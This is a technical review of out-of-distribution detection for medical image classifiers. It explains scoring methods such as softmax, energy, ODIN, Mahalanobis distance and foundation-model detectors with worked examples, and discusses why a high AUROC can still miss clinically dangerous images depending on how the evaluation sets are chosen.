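# Out-of-distribution detection for medical image classifiers: how it is tested, and what AUROC does and does not show about safety

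## What out-of-distribution detection is meant to do in medical imaging

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs unlike the ones a machine-learning system learned from. In medical imaging, the system is usually a classifier, a neural network that takes an image, such as an X-ray, and returns labels such as "pneumonia" or "no finding". Its developers have measured its accuracy only on certain kinds of images. The detector gives each incoming image an OOD score, and the hospital sends images with high scores to a person. Researchers mostly grade detectors by one summary figure, the AUROC, but a detector with a very high AUROC can still fail to flag dangerous images.

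Suppose a hospital runs a classifier trained on frontal chest X-rays of adults, and four unusual films arrive in one week. The first is a lateral view, taken from the side. The second is a frontal film from a newly installed scanner with different contrast. The third shows a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), for which the classifier has no label. The fourth is a knee. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) point out in *A knee cannot have lung disease* that staff label films partly by hand, so when a patient has had several body parts X-rayed, the knee film can end up in the chest queue.

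### Why a classifier labels the knee anyway

Many classifiers end in a function called softmax. The network computes one raw number per label, the logit z, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The probabilities always add up to one, so the classifier can't output "none of these" unless its developers made that a label. The exponential also exaggerates small differences between logits. With three labels and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the top label gets 94%. If its logit were 6 instead of 4, it would get 99%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the image shows a chest. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that when a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, its top label got an average probability of 91%.

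Because one patient can have several findings, chest X-ray classifiers often give each label its own probability, using a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). In principle, then, a classifier could assign a low probability to every label when given a knee X-ray. Wollek and colleagues retrained CheXNet, a widely used chest X-ray model, on 78,468 chest films and tested it on three collections without chest films: mixed body parts, arms and hands, and children's hands. It classified every image as showing lung disease. If a hospital uses such a classifier to order its reading queue, a knee X-ray wrongly flagged for lung disease can push a patient with a real pneumothorax further down.

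The classifier is more likely to make the opposite error on the pneumothorax film in the example and report no disease. In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) trained a model on three chest diseases plus "no disease", leaving out every film that showed any of six other diseases, and then tested it on films that included both groups of disease. The model tended to report "no disease" when one of the six appeared alone. When one of the three trained diseases was also present, it usually still classified the film as abnormal. The effect was modest (0.028 in AUROC, compared with a model that had seen such films in training without their labels), but a false all-clear is the worse error for the patient.

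### From image to referral

The detector computes an OOD score for each scanned image before the classifier's result reaches the report. In the simplest version, the score is one minus the classifier's highest probability, so an image whose top label gets 60% scores 0.40. The software then compares the score with a threshold fixed in advance. If the score is at or below the threshold, the classifier's result goes through automatically. If it is above the threshold, the software withholds the result or marks it as unreliable, and a radiologist reads the image.

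That last step needs a radiologist with time to spare. A simpler version of the same arrangement also takes up human readers' time. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system that could replace one of the two people who read each mammogram in British screening. Fixed rules, rather than an OOD score, excluded mammograms with missing views, low resolution or breast implants. Women whose images the system could not process kept two human readers, so human readings in the simulation fell by 46.4% rather than by half.

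In-distribution (ID) images come from the same source and conditions as the training images, while out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from a different source, condition or class. Whoever runs the evaluation decides where to draw the line. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) treated frontal chest X-rays as ID and lateral views as OOD in one test, then swapped them in another.

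The boundary between in-distribution and OOD images may also differ from the boundary of the product's intended use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses "operational design domain" for the conditions under which a system's safety claims hold, and notes that training data can leave parts of that domain uncovered. For example, an image from a rare scanner can be within the intended use and still be OOD.

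This report distinguishes between covariate shift and semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the images look different but the labels still apply. Hodge and colleagues define this formally as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. The new scanner is a clear example, and the lateral view can also be treated as one, since pneumonia seen from the side is still pneumonia. In a semantic shift, the image shows something that is not among the labels, such as the pneumothorax or the knee.

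Here are ten invented films, sorted by OOD score.

| Film | Status | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| Knee | OOD, semantic shift | 0.95 |
| Lateral chest view | OOD, covariate shift | 0.85 |
| Frontal adult chest with pacemaker | ID | 0.70 |
| Frontal chest of a child | OOD, covariate shift | 0.60 |
| Frontal adult chest | ID | 0.50 |
| Frontal adult chest, new scanner | OOD, covariate shift | 0.45 |
| Frontal adult chest | ID | 0.35 |
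| Frontal adult chest | ID | 0.25 |
| Frontal adult chest, pneumothorax (no such label) | OOD, semantic shift | 0.20 |
| Frontal adult chest | ID | 0.10 |

A threshold of 0.55 flags four films. Three of them are among the five OOD films, so the detection rate is 60% and the miss rate is 40%. The fourth is the pacemaker film, one of the five ID films, so the false-alarm rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 raises the detection rate to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 40%. Catching the pneumothorax requires a threshold below 0.20, which also sends four of the five ID films to the radiologist.

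The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots all these trade-offs, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. For the ten films, the curve passes through (0%, 40%), (20%, 60%), (40%, 80%) and (80%, 100%). The AUROC is the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a random OOD film scores higher than a random ID film. Here the OOD film scores higher in 18 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.72.

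### Four jobs under one name

People may want OOD detection for any of four purposes, and a detector that serves one well can be useless for another.

Rejecting invalid inputs, such as a knee X-ray given to a chest classifier, can be a nearly solved problem. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, separated standard photographs of the retina from other medical images with an AUROC of 1.000. Both a deep network and a small classifier achieved this score, the latter using 39 hand-made measurements, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark. Both were trained on labelled examples of wrong images, and some of the wrong images in the external test came from collections that also appear in the internal set, so the perfect score slightly overstates their performance. Detection is harder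 without labelled examples. In Wollek and colleagues' test, a score based on the chest classifier's largest logit reached AUROCs of only 0.68 to 0.79 on non-chest films, though another, computed from the network's internal features, reached 0.97 or more.

To test whether detection methods could find unseen diseases, Cao and colleagues trained a classifier on ten chest conditions and kept four others back, including pneumothorax, as the new diseases. None of the methods they tried did significantly better than guessing. Shi and colleagues got a much better result, an average AUROC of 0.873 using the network's second-to-last layer, but they first trained the detector on a small set of films in which radiologists had labelled the "unseen" diseases. That approach helps with a disease the developers know about but lack labels for, and is little help with one nobody anticipated.

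Another goal is to catch the classifier's own errors, which is now usually called failure detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated it as a separate problem from the start. One of their classifiers sorted small photographs into 100 categories and got 20.7% of its ordinary test images wrong. Those images were all ID, so a flawless OOD detector would have flagged none of the errors. A detector may also flag the film from the new scanner when the classifier can read it correctly, which wastes a radiologist's time.

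The fourth job is to notice when a hospital's images as a whole have changed. Such changes are routine. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, which covered 498 machines, including most of those in the UK screening programme, found differences in image-processing versions, processing settings and dose levels. The mammograms from a changed machine are still valid, and a detector sensitive enough to flag one of them might flag them all, which would in effect switch the classifier off. Someone needs to know that the machine has changed so that they can recheck the classifier on local cases.

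### What happens to accuracy at another hospital

The case for out-of-distribution detection rests on classifiers doing worse on unfamiliar images, and there is good evidence that they often do. In the studies below, AUROC measures the performance of the diagnostic classifier itself. It is the chance that a randomly chosen film with the disease gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen film without it.

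The best-known early study is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). They trained a pneumonia classifier on films from two American hospital systems. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new films from the same two systems and 0.815 on films from Indiana. Much of that drop comes from an inflated starting figure. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the films from one system, Mount Sinai, and in 1.2% of those from the other, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so ranking films by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. Within each hospital, the same classifier scored 0.805 and 0.733, no better than in Indiana. The models trained at a single hospital give clearer evidence that performance drops at a new one. One trained at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 to 0.717 on NIH films, and one trained at NIH fell from 0.750 to 0.695 on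 Mount Sinai films. Zech and colleagues also showed that a network could identify the hospital a film came from more than 99.9% of the time, so the images contain the information needed for this kind of shortcut.

The problem was more extreme in early COVID-19 classifiers, which learned from positive X-rays taken from publications and websites and negative X-rays from one American hospital. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on outside data. The models relied partly on laterality markers, the letters that show left and right, and swapping these markers between X-rays shifted the predicted odds of COVID-19. Performance can also fall without a change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions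 on the generalizability*, found that a COVID-19 model's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of X-rays from the same institution, collected over a period that ended eleven months later.

Newer models tend to lose less AUROC on data from new sources. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, models trained on one large American collection lost only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points on two others. But a classifier can miss many more cases of a finding even when its AUROC barely drops, because AUROC measures ranking, and a working classifier also needs a cut-off above which it reports a finding. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested a network trained on NIH films on a different hospital's collection, with its cut-offs unchanged. Its average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824, while its sensitivity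 for edema, the share of films with fluid in the lungs that it caught, fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. The network still ranked films with edema above films without it fairly well, but nearly all the films with edema now scored below the cut-off. Sensitivity rose for some other findings, so both the number and the mix of errors changed.

*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports a milder form of the same problem in Thailand. The average AUROC was 0.970 across 13 hospitals, compared with 0.994 in internal testing. Sensitivity fell more, to 66.9% for collapsed lung tissue, though that figure is based on only 118 cases.

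A change of equipment can also make a classifier flag more patients, even when its AUROC stays the same. Kelly and colleagues ran the Google mammography system at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24, without using its results in patient care and with cut-offs chosen on images from around 2016. Its AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the older images. Yet it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests at the two services, where the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. There was already a hint of the cause in the older images, where the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

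A Swiss study found the opposite error, missed cancers. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found that a commercial system, using a single cut-off for its scores, caught 90.5% of cancers on Siemens and GE machines but 65.7% on Philips machines. The Philips figure is based on 35 cancers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 81%. Blum and colleagues suspect that the system was trained on too few Philips images, but could not confirm this.

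### From the softmax baseline to medical benchmarks

The field in its present form begins with Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with the usual test, which takes a classifier trained on one public dataset and uses a different public dataset as the OOD images. Their detector used the classifier's highest softmax probability as its score. Real digits mostly scored even higher than the 91% given to pure noise, which was enough for an AUROC of 0.90.

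*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a method that cut the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID from 34.7% to 4.3% on everyday photographs, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. Cao and colleagues, among others, later tested detection methods on medical images. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) compared 24 methods on 14 medical datasets. All 24 are post-hoc detectors, which work on an already trained classifier without retraining it. The methods that performed best on everyday photographs were often not the best on medical images.

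## How detectors score an image

An image classifier uses many layers of computation to turn an image into a list of numbers called features, often several hundred. A final layer then combines the features into one logit per label. A detector can compute its OOD score from the logits, from the features, or from a separate model of what ordinary images look like. In the formulas below, a higher score always means a less familiar image, so some signs are the reverse of those in the original papers.

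### Scores from the classifier's output

Besides the softmax baseline from Hendrycks and Gimpel, s = 1 − max p(label k), there are two common scores that skip softmax and use the logits directly:

Maximum logit: s = −max z_k

Energy: s = −log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose one image gets logits of 9, 6 and 5, and another gets 4, 1 and 0. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same here, so both images get a top probability of 94% and a score of 0.06. The maximum logit scores are −9 and −4, and the energy scores are −9.07 and −4.07. The second image is less familiar by both of these measures.

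*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the energy score, includes a real pair like this. A classifier trained to sort small everyday photographs into ten categories gave one such photograph a top softmax probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD collections, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, switching from top softmax probability to energy cut the average share of OOD images let through from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six collections.

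Liu and colleagues argue that energy tracks how common an image is in the training data, because training tends to lower the energy of training images. But the link is loose, because training adjusts the classifier's probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy without changing any probability. *TriScore* (2026) notes that energy is also distorted because some labels get larger logits than others on ordinary images, regardless of the evidence in the image. To correct for this, it subtracts each label's average logit before computing the energy.

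None of these scores is best for every network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), softmax did best on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3, and the maximum logit on Swin Transformer.

ODIN, the method that improved so much on the softmax baseline in 2017, alters the image before scoring it. It works out how changing each pixel would affect the top probability, then nudges every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it:

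x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of log max p(label k) with respect to x)

ODIN relies on the assumption that the nudge raises confidence more for familiar images. If the nudge takes a familiar image from 90% to 99% and an unfamiliar one from 90% to 93%, their scores become 0.01 and 0.07, instead of the baseline's 0.10 for both. ODIN also divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) found that the nudge accounted for all of ODIN's gain in AUROC on chest X-rays. But with the nudge alone, nearly every probability was close to 1, which makes it hard to place a threshold. A temperature of 5 spread the probabilities out and left the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

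### Scores from the features

The most widely used feature score is the Mahalanobis distance. The developer runs the training images through the network and records the average feature list μ_c for each class c, plus one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around those averages. For a new image with features f, the score is the distance to the nearest class:

s = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

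Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures distance relative to the usual spread. Suppose a network has only two features, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the nearest class average is (2, 5). An image at (6, 5) is 4 units from the average, but ordinary images vary a lot in that direction, so it scores 4²/4 = 4. An image at (2, 7) is only 2 units away but scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

The formula assumes that each class's features form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested this on networks trained on ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. In one network, SwinV2, the feature norm (the square root of the sum of the squared features) varied far more than the Gaussian assumption allows. Images with large norms got high OOD scores and those with small norms got low scores, whether they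 were familiar or not. Plain black images often have small norms, so the detector can accept them as ID. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the detector missed 58.2% of OOD images with SwinV2 and 31.3% with another network that was slightly worse at classification.

A variant called relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images. It is meant to help detect near-OOD images, which closely resemble the training images.

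The k-nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new image's features to those of the k-th closest training image. If k is 3 and the three closest training images are at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the score is 0.9. This method makes no assumption about how the training images' features are distributed, but the hospital needs a copy of those images or their features. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) points out that privacy, legal and commercial constraints often rule this out.

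The residual score assumes that the features of training images vary mostly along a limited number of directions. Principal component analysis finds these directions, and the score is the length of the part of f outside them. If training images vary only in the first two of three features, an image at (3, 4, 0.5) has a residual of 0.5 and an image at (1, 1, 2) has a residual of 2.

### Combining features, layers and networks

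The residual and the logits contain different information. The final layer usually turns many features into fewer logits, so an image's features can change in some directions without changing any logit. The residual can pick up such a change, but it contains nothing about which class the image resembles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two by treating the residual r as the logit of an extra, "virtual" label for OOD images:

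s = exp(αr) / [exp(αr) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The constant α is the average top logit of the training images divided by their average residual, which puts both on the same scale. Suppose those averages are 8 and 0.5, so α is 16. A typical image with logits of 8, 5 and 4 and a residual of 0.5 scores 0.48. The score would rise to 0.98 if the residual were 0.75, or if the residual stayed at 0.5 but the logits fell to 4, 1 and 0. On one ImageNet network, ViM averaged an AUROC of 0.909 over four OOD collections, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier method.

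Another way to gain information is to use several layers. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks for medical imaging*, report that different kinds of OOD pattern show up best at different depths of the network. Their detector divides the network into sections, called branches, and computes one score per branch:

s_branch = sum over layers of (D − mean of D) / (standard deviation of D)

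The detector takes the Mahalanobis distance D at each layer, subtracts the usual distance for that layer, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the results. If one layer gives 120 where 100 is usual, with a standard deviation of 10, it contributes 2. If another gives 900 where 1,000 is usual, with a standard deviation of 200, it contributes −0.5, and the total is 1.5. Without this rescaling, the layer with the larger distances would dominate the total.

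A deep ensemble uses several networks trained separately on the same images from different random starting points. The detector averages their probabilities and then applies the softmax score. If three networks put the probability of pneumonia, rather than no finding, at 98%, 95% and 3%, each would have a confident score of 0.05 or less by itself. Their average is 65%, which gives a score of 0.35. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less computation by running one network several times with different random parts switched off.

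### Models of what ordinary images look like

Generative methods train a separate network on ID images. In the reconstruction approach, that network compresses or corrupts an image and rebuilds it, and the score is the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. For example, four neighbouring pixels might have brightness values of 10, 12, 11 and 90, where the 90 comes from a metal implant. If the network rebuilds them as 10, 12, 11 and 14, the average squared error is 1,444. A more capable network might rebuild the implant pixel as 86, which would reduce the error to 4. The main weakness of the approach is that a network can rebuild things that were absent from its training images.

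Other methods estimate how probable the image is. A normalising flow, for instance, is a reversible network g that maps images to a standard bell curve, which makes it possible to compute the probability density exactly:

s = −log p(x) = −log p_bell(g(x)) − log |det ∂g/∂x|

The last term corrects for stretching. For a single measurement with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, g is (x − 10)/2, so a value of 10 scores 1.61 and a value of 16 scores 6.11. The score can fail badly on whole images. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, tested a flow called GLOW on six medical datasets, using images from the other datasets as OOD. Its average AUROC was 0.354, which means it usually assigned higher probability to the OOD images than to the ID ones.

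Abdi and colleagues propose a detector based on a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The detector adds noise to an image in five steps, and at each step the network estimates the direction back towards ordinary images. The detector combines the size of these estimates with how fast they change, and flags the image if the result is unusual for ID images. Reconstruction with a diffusion model also adds noise, but then removes it over many steps. The proposed method skips the removal and took 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for reconstruction. Its performance depended heavily on the training images. In detecting unfamiliar types of blood cell, a model trained on tissue slides reached an AUROC of 0.896, while one trained on everyday photographs reached 0.597.

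None of the detectors described so far requires OOD examples, although developers sometimes use such examples to tune settings like ODIN's ε. The detectors differ in their assumptions and other requirements.

| Detector | Needs, besides the classifier | Assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Nothing | Unfamiliar images get a lower top probability |
| Maximum logit, energy | Nothing | Unfamiliar images get smaller logits |
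| ODIN | A gradient calculation for each image, tuned settings | The nudge raises confidence more for familiar images |
| Mahalanobis | Class averages and covariance from training images | Gaussian clouds of equal shape |
| k-nearest neighbours | Features of the training images, kept on site | Unfamiliar images land far from all training images |
| Residual, ViM | Main directions of the training features | Familiar images stay close to those directions |
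| Deep ensemble | Several networks, all trained and run | The networks disagree about unfamiliar images |
| Reconstruction | A generative network, often with many steps per image | The network rebuilds unfamiliar images badly |

### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these scores don't measure whether an image comes from a different distribution than the training images, and that no adjustment to the formulas can fix this. Output scores measure uncertainty about which of the known labels fits. Feature scores measure distance in a space that training has shaped to tell the known labels apart. Both can correlate with whether an image is OOD, but they don't have to.

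Output scores can make ID images look OOD and OOD images look ID. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier divides its probability among them. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the ID images, and took the OOD images from categories outside ImageNet's 1,000, output scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. The medical equivalent would be an ordinary film on the borderline between two diagnoses. In the other direction, a small network trained to separate cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks, as confidently as it classified real trucks. Across 14 larger networks and three OOD collections, output scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images.

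Feature scores can fail even when the classifier is accurate. In the simplest demonstration, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of test images correctly, but using the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks also apply to dogs, and training did not reward features that separate cats from dogs.

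To find out how much of the problem lies in the features themselves, Li and colleagues ran an oracle experiment, which uses information a real detector would not have. They trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features, using four ImageNet networks and three OOD collections. Even this oracle could not cleanly separate new ID images from new OOD images in the harder collections. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Still, the result suggests that the features lack much of the needed information.

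They also found that detectors make poor use of the available information. They identified the main directions of variation in the ID and OOD features together, then kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the two vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. A hospital can't do the same, because the best directions depend on which OOD images turn up. The directions that helped most with unfamiliar ImageNet-style categories worsened detection of textures and of plant and animal photographs.

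Li and colleagues went on to test the usual remedies:

- **Hybrids.** ViM did not consistently beat softmax or Mahalanobis. If ID and OOD images have the same features, they also have the same logits.
- **Ensembles and related methods.** These measure uncertainty about the right network, which shrinks as training data grow. In a small test with an approximate method of this kind, detection got worse as the researchers added ID images.
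- **An extra "other" label.** A network trained to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", could then recognise bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice.
- **Outlier exposure.** This trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all labels when it gets an OOD example. It improved detection of most new categories, but cut accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. In a hospital, that could mean a classifier that reads films from a new scanner less well.
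- **Larger networks.** Even a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data left more than 5% of what the researchers count as irreducible error.

One argument against generative models uses an example in which each image is reduced to a single number. Suppose ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although −2 is much more likely to be ID. Its AUROC is 0.86, while ranking the values from low to high gives 0.92 despite being a worse model of the ID data. Detection depends on the ratio of an image's probability under the OOD distribution to its probability under the ID distribution, and ID images alone can only be used to estimate the second probability.

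### Where the scores hold up

The objection applies most to subtle semantic shift, such as a new disease on an otherwise ordinary film. It applies less to grossly different images, which tend to differ in many features at once. Wollek and colleagues' feature-based score, for example, did well on knees and hands. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports the same pattern for the Mahalanobis distance, which tends to do well when the imaging context changes and poorly when the content changes.

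A network may still contain the information needed to detect OOD images when one score performs poorly. Berger and colleagues trained a classifier to separate enlarged hearts from pneumothorax and used X-rays with fractures as the OOD images. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.580, while ODIN reached 0.841 on the same network.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) argue that a developer can predict which detectors will do well on a network without any OOD images for it. Their predictor uses eight measurements of how tightly and evenly the network's features cluster by class. They fitted it on one type of network and tested it on another. Choosing from the predicted shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55–80% compared with always using the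 best single detector. This only partly answers Li and colleagues, because it helps a developer choose among the available detectors but does not help if they all miss a new disease.

#### Better use of the features

To fix the Mahalanobis distance, Müller and Hein propose first dividing each feature vector by its length, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). In SwinV2, this roughly halved the mismatch between the spread of individual classes and the shared covariance, and detection improved consistently across 44 ImageNet networks. Some of the method's earlier failures therefore came from an easily removed distortion. Normalising still can't separate kinds of images that the network never learned to tell apart, such as cats and dogs.

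Using several layers can help to some extent, because earlier layers keep details that later ones discard. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues, 2025) fitted a flow to normalised features from five depths of a classifier for abdominal CT images. The flow reached an AUROC of 0.938 on other medical images, compared with 0.881 for ViM and 0.647 for the Mahalanobis distance. A flow can also fit more complicated shapes than a Gaussian can, so the extra layers may not account for all of the improvement. The images were also tiny, at 28 by 28 pixels.

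#### Training with OOD examples

Developers who have OOD examples can train a detector on the question that Li and colleagues want answered. For example, one version of Liu and colleagues' method trains the network to give ID images low energy and OOD examples high energy. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the ID images from those OOD examples. The guarantee covers only the examples used in training, so the problem of the hamsters and mice returns.

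#### Vision-language and foundation models

A larger change has come from foundation models, networks trained on very broad collections of images and then reused for many tasks. One kind, the vision-language model, learns from images paired with text and places both in the same feature space. A detector can then compare an image with a written description of each label using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. *In or Out?* (2023) describes a version that uses softmax to turn the similarities into probabilities and takes the highest probability as the score. The developer needs only the names of the labels and no training images.

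Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, adapted this idea to microscope slides of tissue. The ID images were slides of the two most common types of lung cancer. For each type, their detector, ZIO, averages the features of a written description with those of one example slide to get a reference point w_c:

s = −max over c of cosine(f, w_c)

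A slide with similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the two reference points scores −0.6. A slide with similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 scores −0.3, which means it is less familiar.

ZIO separated breast cancer from the two lung cancers with an AUROC of about 0.95, but at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID slides, it also accepted 23–27% of the breast cancers. Its AUROC was at least 0.97 for non-cancerous lung conditions and 0.87 for rare lung cancers. For the rare cancers, the next-best method listed, Mahalanobis distance, reached 0.80. Kahya and colleagues compared ZIO with 40 other detectors that used the same foundation-model features, so the features alone don't explain its lead. However, most of those detectors relied on an additional classifier of a type designed for images rather than precomputed features, which may have lowered their scores.

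These results bear on the claim that feature scores use a space built for another task. A pathology foundation model is trained on far more than two lung cancers, so its features can reflect differences that a two-label classifier does not need. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally helps. But rare cancers of the same organ were still the hardest of the lung tests, which is what their argument implies.

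Detection from text descriptions alone can also fail. In another test, the ID slides had a stain that marks particular proteins, and the OOD slides had the standard stain. Detection from text alone had an AUROC of 0.15 on one large collection of brain tumours, so it usually rated the OOD slides as more familiar than the ID ones. With an example slide included, ZIO's AUROC was 0.996.

#### Comparing an image with the training data directly

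Wagner and colleagues' method comes closer to what Li and colleagues ask for. For each new image, it trains a network to distinguish that image from the training images. An image with an unusual pattern is easier to distinguish, so it takes fewer rounds of training and gets a higher OOD score. The developer keeps the training data, the hospital keeps the new image, and the two sites exchange only the network's parameters. However, the method requires a training run for every image and a working connection to the developer.

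Even a direct comparison can't show which differences matter. Every new film differs from the training films in some way, if only because it shows a different patient. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the user ultimately decides what counts as OOD.

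## Choosing the images that count as familiar and unfamiliar

In an experiment, the evaluator chooses one set of images to count as in-distribution (ID) and another to count as out-of-distribution (OOD). The AUROC measures how well the detector separates those two sets. With a different OOD set, the same detector on the same classifier can go from perfect separation to little better than guessing.

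Lotfi and colleagues show how far the figure can move. Besides the tiny abdominal CT images, they tested their flow-based detector on whole brain scans. The classifier graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on T1-weighted MRI. (T1, T2 and FLAIR are different settings of an MRI scanner, each of which brings out different tissue.) They used 21 OOD sets, including these:

| OOD set | AUROC |
|---|---|
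| Abdominal MRI | 1.000 |
| Brain CT | 0.991 |
| FLAIR scans of patients from the ID test set | 0.878 |
| Children with glioblastoma | 0.805 |
| Healthy young adults | 0.627 |
| Patients in sub-Saharan Africa | 0.601 |
| Stroke patients | 0.590 |

The AUROC over all 21 sets was 0.846, but that figure depends on which kinds of images are included. The average was 0.95 for artefacts, other types of scan and other organs, but only 0.69 for new patient groups and new diagnoses.

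The choice of ID images also matters. Lotfi and colleagues counted 80 scans from a hospital in Bern as ID because the scan type, organ and disease were the same as in the training data, although the classifier had never trained on scans from that hospital. They counted the African scans as OOD because the images tend to be of lower quality and the disease more advanced, although those patients also had gliomas. Another evaluator could reasonably have counted both sets as ID or both as OOD.

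### Five ways to build an OOD set

| OOD images | Clinical event they stand for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another dataset, organ or type of scan | A file goes to the wrong classifier | Often too easy |
| A class held out of training | A patient has a disease the developers did not label | Works only if the training images really lack that class |
| Another scanner or hospital | The hospital buys new equipment, or the product launches at a new site | Several things change at once |
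| Images with artefacts | The patient moves, or a transfer damages the file | Artificial damage may not look like the real kind |
| Non-medical photographs | A user uploads the wrong file | Rare where scanners send images directly |

Evaluators often call held-out classes "near-OOD" and other datasets "far-OOD", and expect the far ones to be easier to detect. Abdi and colleagues built their tests this way. On microscope images of tissue, their detector followed the expected pattern, with an AUROC of 0.646 on held-out classes and 0.999 on other datasets. On COVID-19 X-rays, the AUROC was higher on held-out classes (0.893) than on other datasets (0.707). "Near" and "far" describe how the evaluator made the sets, and either can be harder for a given detector. For datasets with only two classes, Abdi and colleagues trained on healthy images and held out the diseased ones. This tests whether a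 detector can identify disease at all, which is a different task from identifying a new disease among known ones.

Testing on scans from another hospital is realistic, but the results are hard to interpret. The African scans differ from the training scans in both image quality and stage of disease, so the AUROC of 0.601 can't be attributed to either alone. Gutbrod and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the scanner by using a single dementia study and withholding every T1 scan from one scanner model from training.

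Some artefacts are much easier to detect than others. Lotfi and colleagues' detector caught simulated head movement and random noise perfectly, but reached only 0.616 on scans with artificially lowered resolution and 0.743 on scans misaligned with the standard brain template.

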